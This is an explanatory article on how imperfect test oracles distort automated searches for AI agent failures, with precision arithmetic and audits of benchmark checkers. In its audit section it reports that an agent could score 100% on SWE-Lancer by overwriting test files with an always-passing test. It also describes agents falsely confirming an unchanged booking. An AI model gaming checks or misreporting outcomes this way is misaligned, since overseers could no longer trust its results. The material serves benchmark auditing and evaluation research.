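# The test oracle problem in automated searches for AI agent failures

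## What an automated failure search is and why it needs an oracle

An automated failure search is a program that looks for situations in which an AI agent fails. It generates tasks, runs the agent on each one and keeps the tasks on which the agent failed. Developers use these searches because a fixed set of test tasks covers only a small part of what an agent will meet in use. The search needs a test oracle to decide whether the agent failed on each run. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. Oracles make mistakes, so the search will report some failures that never happened and miss others that did.

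### Agents, trajectories and environments

An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools in an environment. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a software system in which the model selects the actions and ordinary code carries them out, stores state and connects to outside services. Suppose an airline runs such an agent for customer service, and a customer asks to move her reservation from Friday morning to Friday evening. The agent looks up the reservation, searches for seats, calls a tool to change the booking, and then replies to her.

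The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages and actions in that run and of what the environment returned. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also counts the agent's reasoning as part of it, and points out that many failures appear in the trajectory but not in the final answer.

The environment is everything the agent can read or change. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represent it as a graph of data, tools and schemas (descriptions of how the data are structured), so that a program can produce new versions of an online shop or an airline booking system. An environment configuration is one specific state of the environment. For example, the evening flight might have a single seat left, or the booking tool might return an error on the first call. The configuration is part of the test input, as is the customer's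 request. Barr and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, where the stimuli that affect a test include database contents and platform settings as well as the explicit input.

### The search loop

A search begins by proposing a candidate, which is one task together with one configuration of the environment. A question with a reference answer might be enough to test a chatbot, but testing an agent takes more. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds each candidate from four parts: a working environment, an instruction, a checker that returns pass or fail, and a reference solution that shows the task is solvable. The system starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once, and a language model rebuilds each task in a new setting. Before the agent sees the rebuilt task, the system uses two control runs to check that the reference solution passes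 and that doing nothing fails. The system also inspects the checker's source code, and a separate reviewing agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

Next the search runs the agent on the candidate, often more than once, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. ProbeAgent runs it three times per environment. The search then scores each run and uses the scores to choose what to try next. A common method is to keep the candidates on which the agent did worst and vary them slightly. Huang and colleagues' system instead responds to a new type of failure by scheduling three "sibling" tasks, which keep the condition suspected of causing the error and change the domain, the data or the output format. If the agent didn't save a report after analyzing a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. After three sibling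 attempts in a row, the search returns to the benchmark tasks to look for new failures.

When the budget runs out, the search reports its failures, but searches differ in what they count as one failure. Huang and colleagues count diagnosed errors, so a single unsuccessful run can add several to the total. Their 1,244 failures come from 347 generated environments. Counting failing candidates instead would give a different number from the same runs.

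### Why the fitness score and the oracle differ

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, give this loop a formal frame. Their tool tests applications such as an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants, and it found more failures than random testing did. They define a search problem as a tuple P = (AUT, D, F, O):

- AUT is the application under test.
- D ⊆ ℝⁿ is the search domain. Each point x in D encodes one candidate.
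- F: D → ℝᵐ is the fitness function, which gives a candidate m graded scores.
- O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} is the oracle. A candidate x induces a failure if O(F(x)) = 1.

For the restaurant assistant, x lists features of a request, such as the cuisine, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording and any dropped words. A language model turns the list into a sentence. The search starts from 20 random requests, swaps features between them, alters a few at random and keeps the best-ranked requests for the next round. The same setup works for agents if D also covers the environment configuration. But an agent that behaves randomly can score differently on the same x, so F(x) is a single draw from a range of possible scores.

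The fitness score guides the search, and the oracle labels the results. A pass-or-fail verdict is a poor guide because if all 20 requests pass, the search has no basis for preferring one to another. A graded score ranks even the requests that pass. In a second application, which tests whether language models give unsafe answers, Sorokin and colleagues therefore have a language model score each answer between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe) during the search, which tries to lower that score. Afterwards, the same model uses a different prompt to give each answer a binary verdict. For the restaurant assistant, a test fails if the score for the wording of the reply or the score for the match between the venue and the request falls below 0.75. Sorokin and colleagues chose this threshold as a value between a perfect fit (1.0) and a borderline one (0.5). A stricter threshold would produce more failures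 from the same runs.

The search's guidance and the oracle have different jobs, but they can depend on the same data. The restaurant oracle uses the numbers that the search minimizes, so an error in the score both steers the search toward wrongly scored cases and ends up in the failure count. The two can be separated. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for cases in which an agent misuses information it has stored from earlier conversations. Where the search can observe what the agent retrieves, it keeps a candidate that reaches a memory entry no earlier candidate had reached or produces a new pattern of retrieved entries. It records the failure verdict separately and does not use it to choose which candidates to keep. Such a search can still report failures that are not real, but its guidance does not directly reward finding them.

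### Where the oracle problem comes from

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to Howden (1978), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker addressed the harder case of programs whose correct output nobody can know in practice, for instance because they were written to find an answer people did not have. One remedy is a pseudo-oracle, her term for a second program written separately to do the same job. The tester compares the two programs' outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because both programs could share a mistake.

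By 2012 the literature was sizeable, and Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from it into four groups. Specified oracles (317 publications) judge a program's behavior against a formal specification. Derived oracles (245) judge it against some other artifact, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or Weyuker's second program. Implicit oracles (76) catch faults that are obvious whatever the program is for, such as a crash. The remaining 56 publications address cases with no automatic oracle, and try to reduce the work of the human who judges the behavior instead.

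Searches for agent failures mostly use four kinds of oracle. A task checker is a program that compares the outcome of a run with a stored or computed expectation, such as the correct final reservation. A state invariant is a condition that must hold in every state of the environment, whatever the task, for example that no seat belongs to two passengers. A property specification is a formal rule about the order or content of events in a trajectory, for example that the agent must get a customer's consent before charging her card. A judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and returns a verdict or a score.

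### Why agents make it harder

In ordinary testing, an input often has one right output. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable results. What is acceptable may also depend on who is asking. An oracle has to accept all of these results and still catch real failures. Implicit oracles help less with agents than with conventional programs, because an agent can give a polite but wrong answer without crashing or showing an error message.

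Long trajectories also make failures harder to judge. Huo and colleagues mention trajectories of more than 40 steps in software project repair, and the effect of an early misunderstanding may appear only at the end. An oracle that checks only the outcome can miss a forbidden step, while one that checks every step may flag a harmless detour. A single run is also incomplete evidence because agents behave randomly, and a candidate that fails today may pass tomorrow with no change to the agent.

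The environment's state also changes during the run, and sometimes the oracle changes it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audits τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that simulates customer service. The benchmark's oracle works out what the database should contain by running the reference actions in the same database it is grading, so a reading taken at the wrong time can capture the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. Chen also objects more generally that every test run uses the oracle without testing it.

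### False failures and missed failures

The customer in the earlier example wants to fly on Friday evening. Two flights have seats at the same price, one at 18:10 and one at 20:40, and she has no preference. The agent books the later one. If the task checker's stored expectation is the 18:10 flight, it returns "fail", although the agent did what she asked. This is a false failure, meaning that the oracle flags a failure that did not occur.

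Now suppose the booking tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent tells the customer that she is on the evening flight. An oracle that looks only for a confirmation in the agent's last message returns "pass", so it misses the failure: the customer is still booked on the morning flight. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the terms "false alarm" and "miss" from decision theory, and treats oracles as heuristics that sometimes point to the wrong decision. The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided here because it can refer to either mistake, depending on whether "positive" means a pass or a failure.

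A verdict can be right and still be hard to interpret, as two runs from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) show. Both use the broken booking tool, planted in a simulated airline. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and reads the unchanged reservation only afterwards. In the other, it reads the unchanged reservation first and then makes the same false statement. The customer is equally misled in both runs, but the second agent had already seen evidence to the contrary, while the first trusted a tool that had reported success. Whether the first agent's trust counts as a failure depends on whether its job included checking. Across the faults they planted, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only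 17 of them.

Barr and colleagues define the two mistakes formally. They assume a ground truth G, an oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has except in trivial cases. D(a) means that a real oracle D accepts behavior a, and G(a) means that G accepts it. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so it never misses a failure, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it never reports a false one. An oracle that fails every run is sound and one that passes every run is complete, but an oracle generally cannot be both.

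They also allow for oracles that answer with some randomness, as a language-model judge does. If the oracle is right more often than not on a given case, asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as low as needed. But if a judge misreads a certain kind of booking seven times out of ten, the same procedure makes the wrong verdict more likely. A search that varies its earlier hits will keep producing bookings of that kind, so this systematic error will recur.

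### What a verdict rests on

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) examines what gives a test's verdict its authority in 83 studies where a language model helps to supply the oracle for a piece of software. It separates the source of an oracle's authority from its form and from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A test may assert that 1900 is not a leap year because a written rule excludes it, or because a language model produced that answer from its training. The line of code is the same in both cases, but someone who disputes the verdict can be shown a supporting document only in the first.

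Of the 83 studies, 35 base the verdict on a specification, most often documentation or requirements in ordinary language. Another 17 use the existing code or its tests, which can reveal later changes but not a bug that is already there. A further 17 rely only on the model's own knowledge, the one source with no counterpart in the classification by Barr and colleagues. The rest use criteria that a person supplied (7), a separate implementation (5) or an earlier version (2). Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any external specification.

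Mughal and Bilal excluded studies that test a language model, so these counts describe ordinary software, not searches for agent failures. The distinction still applies to those searches. The term "language-model judge" describes a mechanism but leaves open what the judge bases its verdict on. If the airline's rebooking policy is in the prompt, the judge can use it. Otherwise, the judge relies on what it learned about airlines in general, which may not match this airline's policy.

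A more authoritative source is not always more accurate, though, and Mughal and Bilal say that their ordering of sources is conceptual. A faulty specification can be less accurate than a well-tested reference program. Measuring how often an oracle errs takes separate work, and only 13 of the 83 studies did it in the most direct way, by planting faults to see whether the oracle would catch them. Oracles too weak to detect faults come up as a problem in 38 studies, and oracles so strict that they reject correct behavior come up in 11. The second problem is more visible in a failure search because every false failure appears in the user's list of results, while missed failures do not.

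## The arithmetic of searching with an imperfect oracle

The proportion of reported failures that are real depends on the oracle's error rates and on how often the agent fails. When failures are rare, most of the failures a search reports can be false even if the oracle passes 95% of correct runs.

### Precision and the base rate

The calculation needs four quantities:

- π is the base rate, the share of true failures among the candidates that were run.
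- Se is the sensitivity, the share of true failures that the oracle flags.
- Sp is the specificity, the share of correct runs that the oracle passes.
- φ = 1 − Sp is the false-failure rate.

If the search runs N candidates, Nπ of them are true failures and the oracle flags NπSe of those. The other N(1 − π) runs are correct, and the oracle wrongly flags N(1 − π)φ of them. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are true failures:

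precision = πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)φ)

In a search of 10,000 candidates with a base rate of 1%, the agent fails on 100 candidates and runs correctly on 9,900. An oracle with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-failure rate of 5% flags 90 of the failures and 495 of the correct runs. The search therefore reports 585 failures with a precision of 15%.

Suppose the developers improve the agent so that it fails a tenth as often, which lowers the base rate to 0.1%. The oracle now flags 9 true failures and about 500 false ones, so the reported count falls by only 13%, from 585 to about 508. Even if the agent never failed, the oracle would still report 500 failures.

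Better sensitivity hardly improves precision. If the oracle caught all 100 failures in the first example, precision would rise only to 17%. With sensitivity at 0.9, 50% precision requires a false-failure rate of about 0.9%, and 90% precision requires about 0.1%.

Rates that low are hard to establish with a small validation sample. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares several judges on faulty and clean agent trajectories. One judge that examined individual steps flagged none of the clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false-failure rate reached 4%. At 4%, the search above would report 396 false failures alongside 90 real ones. A judge that looked only at outcomes flagged 33% of the clean runs, a rate that would produce more than 3,000 false failures in the same search.

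Ioannidis (2005) applied the same formula to science in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. A tested hypothesis corresponds to the candidate, and a statistically significant result corresponds to the flag. In his example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten have one. With 60% power and the usual 5% threshold, a result that just reaches significance has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. He also describes a "null field", in which there is nothing to discover and the published effects measure only the field's bias. Likewise, when a failure search tests an agent that never fails, its 500 reported failures measure only the oracle's false positives.

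Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that under this model, no study can provide more than modest evidence. The formula has a related weakness in failure search, because it gives every flag the same chance of being real. A reservation missing from the database is stronger evidence of a failure than a judge's complaint about tone, so it would be better to estimate precision separately for each kind of flag.

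The comparison between the two agents also assumes that the oracle's error rates stay the same as the agent improves, which they may not. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often wrong programs pass the tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Wrong programs passed 1.5% of the time for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of the time for the stronger GPT-4o, so the tests' sensitivity was about 98% for one model and 69% for the other. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a similar change in robotics. A judge that uses camera images accepted 31.1% of one type of failed run before the robot's control policy improved, and 50.0% of those that remained afterwards. A falling failure count can therefore also mean that the oracle misses a larger share of the remaining failures.

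### One flag among many tries

The formula assumes one run and one verdict per candidate. Many searches try a candidate several times and keep it if the oracle flags any of the tries. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n tries is

1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ

With a false-failure rate of 2%, a candidate on which the agent never fails has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 tries. In the population of 10,000 candidates with a 1% base rate, judging each candidate once at this rate would flag 90 true failures and 198 false ones, for a precision of 31%. Under the "at least one flag" rule with 50 tries, the search would report all 100 true failures and about 6,300 false ones, for a precision below 2%.

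A search that tests many explanations and reports any that fit can also report false ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines searches for kinds of question on which a language model errs unusually often. As a control, it shuffles the errors at random 50,000 times, so any pattern found afterwards is due to chance. In one setting, the search reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles. Requiring the pattern to reappear in held-out data cut this to 8.4%.

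A stricter rule, which keeps a candidate only when at least two of three verdicts are "fail", has the opposite effect. It cuts a 2% false-failure rate to about 0.12%. If the agent fails on every run of a truly failing candidate, sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 0.97 and precision reaches 89%.

Both results assume that the oracle's errors are independent across tries. If the oracle always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, 50 tries flag 2% of the correct candidates, just as one try does, and the two-of-three rule removes none of these false flags. If the errors are partly dependent, the "at least one flag" rule flags between 2% and 64% of the correct candidates, and the two-of-three rule removes fewer false flags than it would under independence.

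### When the search follows the oracle

A directed search returns to regions the oracle flagged before, so a model of it must specify where the oracle makes mistakes. For example, the search space might have three regions. In 1% of the space, the agent fails and the oracle flags it. In another 2%, the agent succeeds but the oracle always flags it, for instance because the task checker accepts only one of two suitable flights. In the remaining 97%, the agent succeeds and the oracle passes it.

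If the search samples 10,000 candidates at random, it reports 100 true failures and 200 false ones. Suppose it then learns to propose only candidates that the oracle flags, with true and false failures in the same ratio as before. It now reports all 10,000 candidates as failures, of which about 3,333 are real. The number of reported failures has risen about 33 times, but precision is still one third.

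The two regions need not be equally easy to reach. Let g_F be the factor by which the search multiplies the share of candidates that land among the true failures, and g_E the same factor for the region of oracle errors. Then

precision = 0.01g_F / (0.01g_F + 0.02g_E) = 1 / (1 + 2g_E/g_F)

A search's effect on precision depends only on how much it boosts the error region relative to the true failures. If it boosts the error region three times as much, precision falls to 14%. This could happen because entering the error region takes only a small edit, such as adding a second acceptable flight, which is easier than finding a situation that confuses a capable agent. It could also happen because wrongly judged cases get more extreme scores. But if the search boosts the true failures four times as much as the error region, precision rises to 67%, so directed search need not lower precision. *When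 the World Is the Test Suite* warns that a search may favor candidates that exploit a judge's recurring errors, and says that nobody has measured this systematically for searches over programs.

This makes the raw count a poor way to compare search methods. Suppose two methods each run 10,000 candidates in this space. Method A increases sampling of both regions tenfold and reports 1,000 true failures and 2,000 false ones. Method B increases sampling of the true failures fivefold and the error region 25-fold, so it reports 500 true failures and 5,000 false ones. Method B reports 5,500 failures to Method A's 3,000 but finds half as many true ones. Using the same oracle for both methods does not make the comparison fair, because the two methods send it different cases.

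In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI system. Researchers often compare attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing these rates is meaningful if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures them validly. Comparing the best of several attempts with a single attempt fails the first condition, much as comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would. Method B fails the second condition, valid measurement.

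The two-region model leaves out missed failures and counts candidates instead of distinct bugs, so its 3,333 true failures could all be one bug in different wordings. A search that rewards novelty would repeat itself less, but it would also favor new ways to trigger the oracle's errors.

### Three sources of noise

Rechecking a reported failure can mean running the agent again, judging the same trajectory again, or using a different oracle. Which check is useful depends on the source of the noise.

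| Source of noise | Run the agent again | Judge the same run again | Ask a second, independent oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent behavior | Shows how often the agent fails | No help, because the run did fail | No help, for the same reason |
| Random oracle error | Averages out, but mixed with the agent's own variation | Averages out | Removes most of it |
| Systematic oracle error | Usually recurs | Recurs | Removes errors that the two oracles do not share |

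**Random variation in agent behavior** can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a benchmark of software repair tasks. Single-run pass rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The variation persisted even with the model's temperature set to 0, which is meant to make its output as predictable as possible.

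Results on individual tasks vary more. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, analyzes three runs of the same agent. Of 32 easy tasks, the agent solved 18 at least once but only 7 in all three runs. A failure search would report 25 of these tasks if it required at least one failed run, and 14 if it required three. The two lists can differ without either containing a false failure, since the agent did fail on those runs. More runs would show how often it fails on each task.

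The environment can also add randomness. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search on a single driving simulator may evolve "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next. The paper prioritizes tests that have the same outcome on different simulators.

Random oracle error means that the oracle gives different verdicts on the same trajectory. Judging the trajectory again works well here, for the same reason that repeating studies works in science. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended Ioannidis's calculation and showed that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. It cites a survey of gene-disease associations in which only 6 of the 166 associations studied at least three times replicated consistently.

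Majority voting doesn't remove **systematic oracle error**. If the oracle usually gets a verdict wrong, the majority will be wrong even more often. Iyengar works out when this lowers precision for judges that accept or reject answers. The precision attainable with a large budget falls whenever majority voting multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. In a failure search, the judge flags failures instead of accepting answers, so this precision falls whenever re-judging multiplies false failures by a larger factor than true ones.

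Iyengar tested this on answers to mathematics and science questions, sending each call to one of eight language-model judges at random. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls instead of one lowered the attainable precision on 61% of the tasks and barely changed the average. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls raised average precision from 0.57 to 0.64. A developer would have to try repeated judging on labeled examples to know whether it helps.

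Rerunning the agent can also hide a systematic error in the checker. If the checker accepts only the 18:10 flight and the agent books the 20:40 on two runs out of three, the candidate looks like an intermittent failure, even though all three runs were correct.

A second oracle can remove systematic errors if its errors are independent of the first oracle's. In the example with 585 reported failures, suppose two oracles each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-failure rate of 5%, and the search keeps only the candidates that both flag. This leaves 81 true failures and about 25 false ones, raising precision from 15% to 77%.

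Two language models rarely meet this condition. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If both kinds of mistake had a correlation of 0.56 in the example, the second oracle would leave 86 true failures and about 288 false ones, a precision of only 23%. The 0.56 comes from a different task, so this result is an illustration and not an estimate for agent trajectories.

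Judges in larger panels also make correlated errors. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this measure, Hossain and colleagues' panel of ten judges, which consisted of five smaller models with two different prompts each, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

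A judge and a task checker probably share fewer errors than two judges do, because they work in different ways. They can still share an error, for example if both rely on the same outdated airline policy.

### The optimizer's curse

A search that ranks candidates by a noisy score also tends to overrate its top candidate, even if the score is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest estimate. The chosen option's estimate is likely to be too high, so on average the option is worth less than estimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

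A failure search looks for the replies with the lowest scores. Suppose every reply of an agent deserves 0.90, the judge's scores are roughly normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score below 0.75 counts as a failure, as in the restaurant tests by Sorokin and colleagues. The lowest score among 20 replies then averages 0.81, which passes. Among 10,000 replies, the lowest score averages 0.71 and about 13 fall below the threshold, so the larger search reports failures even though the agent's replies are no worse.

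The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The expected disappointment is 0.54 when neighbors are one standard deviation apart (the original paper had 0.22) and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. A search on an agent with a few severe weaknesses will therefore mostly rank them correctly. The ranking is least reliable when the agent handles all candidates about equally well, which is also when the base rate is likely to be low.

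Scoring the chosen candidates again, without selecting on the new scores, removes the effect if the errors are random. In the example, the 13 flagged replies would average 0.90 the second time. But if the judge always marks down a certain kind of reply, the new scores will be just as low.

Selecting by extreme scores can also work better than accepting everything above a threshold. Iyengar shows that with many candidates, the precision of the top choice approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be above or below the average for accepted candidates. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% correct on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than asking a single judge once. For a failure search, this suggests checking a sample of the most extreme cases by hand, because the oracle's average precision may not apply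 to them.

### The limit on resampling, and its mirror image

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analyzed a search for successes instead of failures. A language model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests, and submits that one. Some wrong programs also pass. The chance that the submitted program is correct cannot exceed P(correct | pass), the share of passing programs that are correct, however many programs the model writes. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than this, the weaker model cannot match it by writing more programs.

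To measure the limit, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to decide which were correct. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The larger test sets can be faulty too. On 28 tasks in a second benchmark, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, mainly because of a bug in how the larger set compared large numbers, so the researchers excluded those tasks.

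In a failure search, the unwanted finds are correct runs that the oracle flags. Iyengar's exact formula for resampling carries over with the roles exchanged. Let a = πSe be the chance that one try produces a flagged true failure, and s = πSe + (1 − π)φ the chance that it produces any flag. If the search stops at its first flag or after N tries, it ends with a real failure with probability

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

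As N grows, the probability approaches a/s, the same formula as for precision. With a 1% base rate, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-failure rate of 5%, the probability is 14.6% after 50 tries and never exceeds 15.4%.

The limit can get worse as a search goes on. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. In their example, which uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of the tasks are hard, and Llama solves them 13% of the time, against 87% for the easy ones. The tests reject three quarters of the wrong programs. After one rejected attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, because Llama usually solves an easy task on the first attempt. Attempts that follow a rejection are therefore mostly on hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right.

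Something similar can happen when a search tries several variants of each task and moves on after the first flag. Suppose the agent fails on half the variants of 10% of the tasks and never fails on the rest, and the oracle has the same error rates as before. Then 49% of the flags on first variants are true failures. On sixth variants, which the search tries only when the oracle passed the first five, 5% of the flags are true failures, because the search has already left most of the tasks the agent sometimes fails. A search that keeps varying the variants it has already flagged avoids this effect, but it also returns to the false flags.

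Unlike resampling, which submits a single program, a failure search submits a list that people can check. A larger budget therefore keeps adding real failures to the list, even if precision never improves. The limit is then the reviewers' time. At 5% precision, they read 20 reports for each real failure. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they penalized wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free.

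The limit disappears only if the oracle never makes the kind of mistake that the search collects. For resampling, a proof checker meets this condition because it accepts no invalid proofs. A failure search needs an oracle that never flags a correct run. Missed failures do less harm to precision, since another try may produce a similar failure that the oracle does flag. But if the oracle misses every failure of a certain type, the search will never report that type, no matter how many tries it makes.

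## Task checkers and what audits of them find

A task checker usually gives the same verdict each time it grades the same outcome, so most of its mistakes are systematic. Finding them requires auditing the checker. Audits of popular agent benchmarks have found checkers that fail correct runs and others that pass agents that do nothing.

### How a task checker reaches a verdict

Most checkers depend on a reference solution, which is one known way to complete the task. τ-bench compares a hash of the database the agent left with a hash of the one the reference actions produce. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data change. τ-bench also requires certain strings, such as a price, to appear in the agent's replies. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds checks written in ordinary language and checks that the agent took particular actions.

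Coding benchmarks grade agents by running tests. SWE-bench gives the agent a code repository and a report of a problem with it, then grades the agent's patch (its change to the code) with tests the agent never sees. The tests come from the change the project's developers made to fix the problem. Some fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied. Others, called regression tests, already pass and must keep passing.

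*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of rules for each kind of checker. In a state comparison, the expected result should include every state that a successful run can reach. It should also cover data the agent should leave alone, and be complex enough that a trivial change cannot match it. A string match should accept equivalent wordings but not let an agent pass by listing every possible answer. For unit tests, the checklist says that developers should verify each test and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

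### Strict checkers and false failures

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of her other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent tells her $708. The final database is right and all five expected actions match, but the checker fails the run because the reply does not contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations she asked to cancel.

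In some tasks the stored answer is wrong, and in others it is only one of several defensible answers. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline policy in τ²-bench, which forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets any customer change cabin. The policy leaves open whether a customer may upgrade first and then change flights. An agent could justify either reading, but the checker accepts only one.

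Gaps of this kind affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three models, with four runs per task, succeeded on 37% of runs on those tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest drop, from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on these seven, while the other two models dropped by about five percentage points each. Cao takes this as evidence that the seven tasks are not merely harder, since extra difficulty should have affected the strongest model least. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the developers of the next version, τ³-bench, independently revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven.

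Their revisions changed the customers' instructions or the stored actions, but not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the upgrade question now have opposite answers. A failure search that generates new airline tasks from the same policy would encounter the same gap. The retail policy also has gaps, but they affected no tasks because the retail tools block the disputed actions.

### Lax checkers and missed failures

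Some τ-bench requests are ones the agent should refuse, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. The checker counts these tasks as solved if the database has not changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% reported for an agent using GPT-4o. An agent that crashed on its first step would also pass these tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a related case in which a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to a human without returning either. The checker passed the run because the expected database was also unchanged.

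Other lax checkers test a proxy for success. KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, counted an attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a database log, even if the database had never executed the command. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

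### When the search changes the environment

A stored answer is written for one configuration of the environment. Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for the cheapest wireless keyboard under $80. The shop sells two, K1 at $60 and K2 at $70, so the checker's stored answer is an order for K1. A failure search then edits the catalog.

| Edit by the search | Correct response | Verdict if the checker still expects K1 |
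|---|---|---|
| K1's price rises to $75 | Order K2 | Fail |
| K1 leaves the catalog | Order K2 | Fail |
| Both keyboards leave the catalog | Tell the customer that nothing fits | Fail |

All three verdicts are false failures. In the first row, the checker may also pass an agent that orders K1, which is now the wrong keyboard. A search that builds on its earlier hits would keep making such edits.

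τ-bench's method would replay the reference actions in the edited shop, which fixes only part of the problem. After the price change, the replay orders K1 at $75, so the price is up to date but the choice is still wrong. If K1 is gone, the replayed order returns an error, and the expected database may contain no order. An agent that does nothing would then pass, and one that orders K2 would fail.

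Generated variants sometimes invalidate the original answer. Huang and colleagues found that this happened in 2.2% of 222 eligible variants. Environments can also change without anyone editing them. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

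One remedy is to compute the expectation from the current environment. For the keyboard, a program would select the cheapest model under $80 from the edited catalog, accept either model if two tie, and expect an explanation if none qualifies. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, use this approach for tasks in which a record changes while the agent is working. In one task the agent approves an insurance claim, and the right amount is

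approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

With a claim of $1,200, a deductible of $200 and a limit of $900, the agent should approve $900. If the limit rises to $1,100 before the approval, the correct amount becomes $1,000, which differs from both the old amount and the new limit.

The search must also show that the changed task is solvable. Kadu and colleagues require a scripted run to complete each generated instance, because a template that usually works can still produce an impossible booking. They also run deliberately careless scripts to confirm that the checker fails them. If one of these checks cannot run, the system rejects the candidate.

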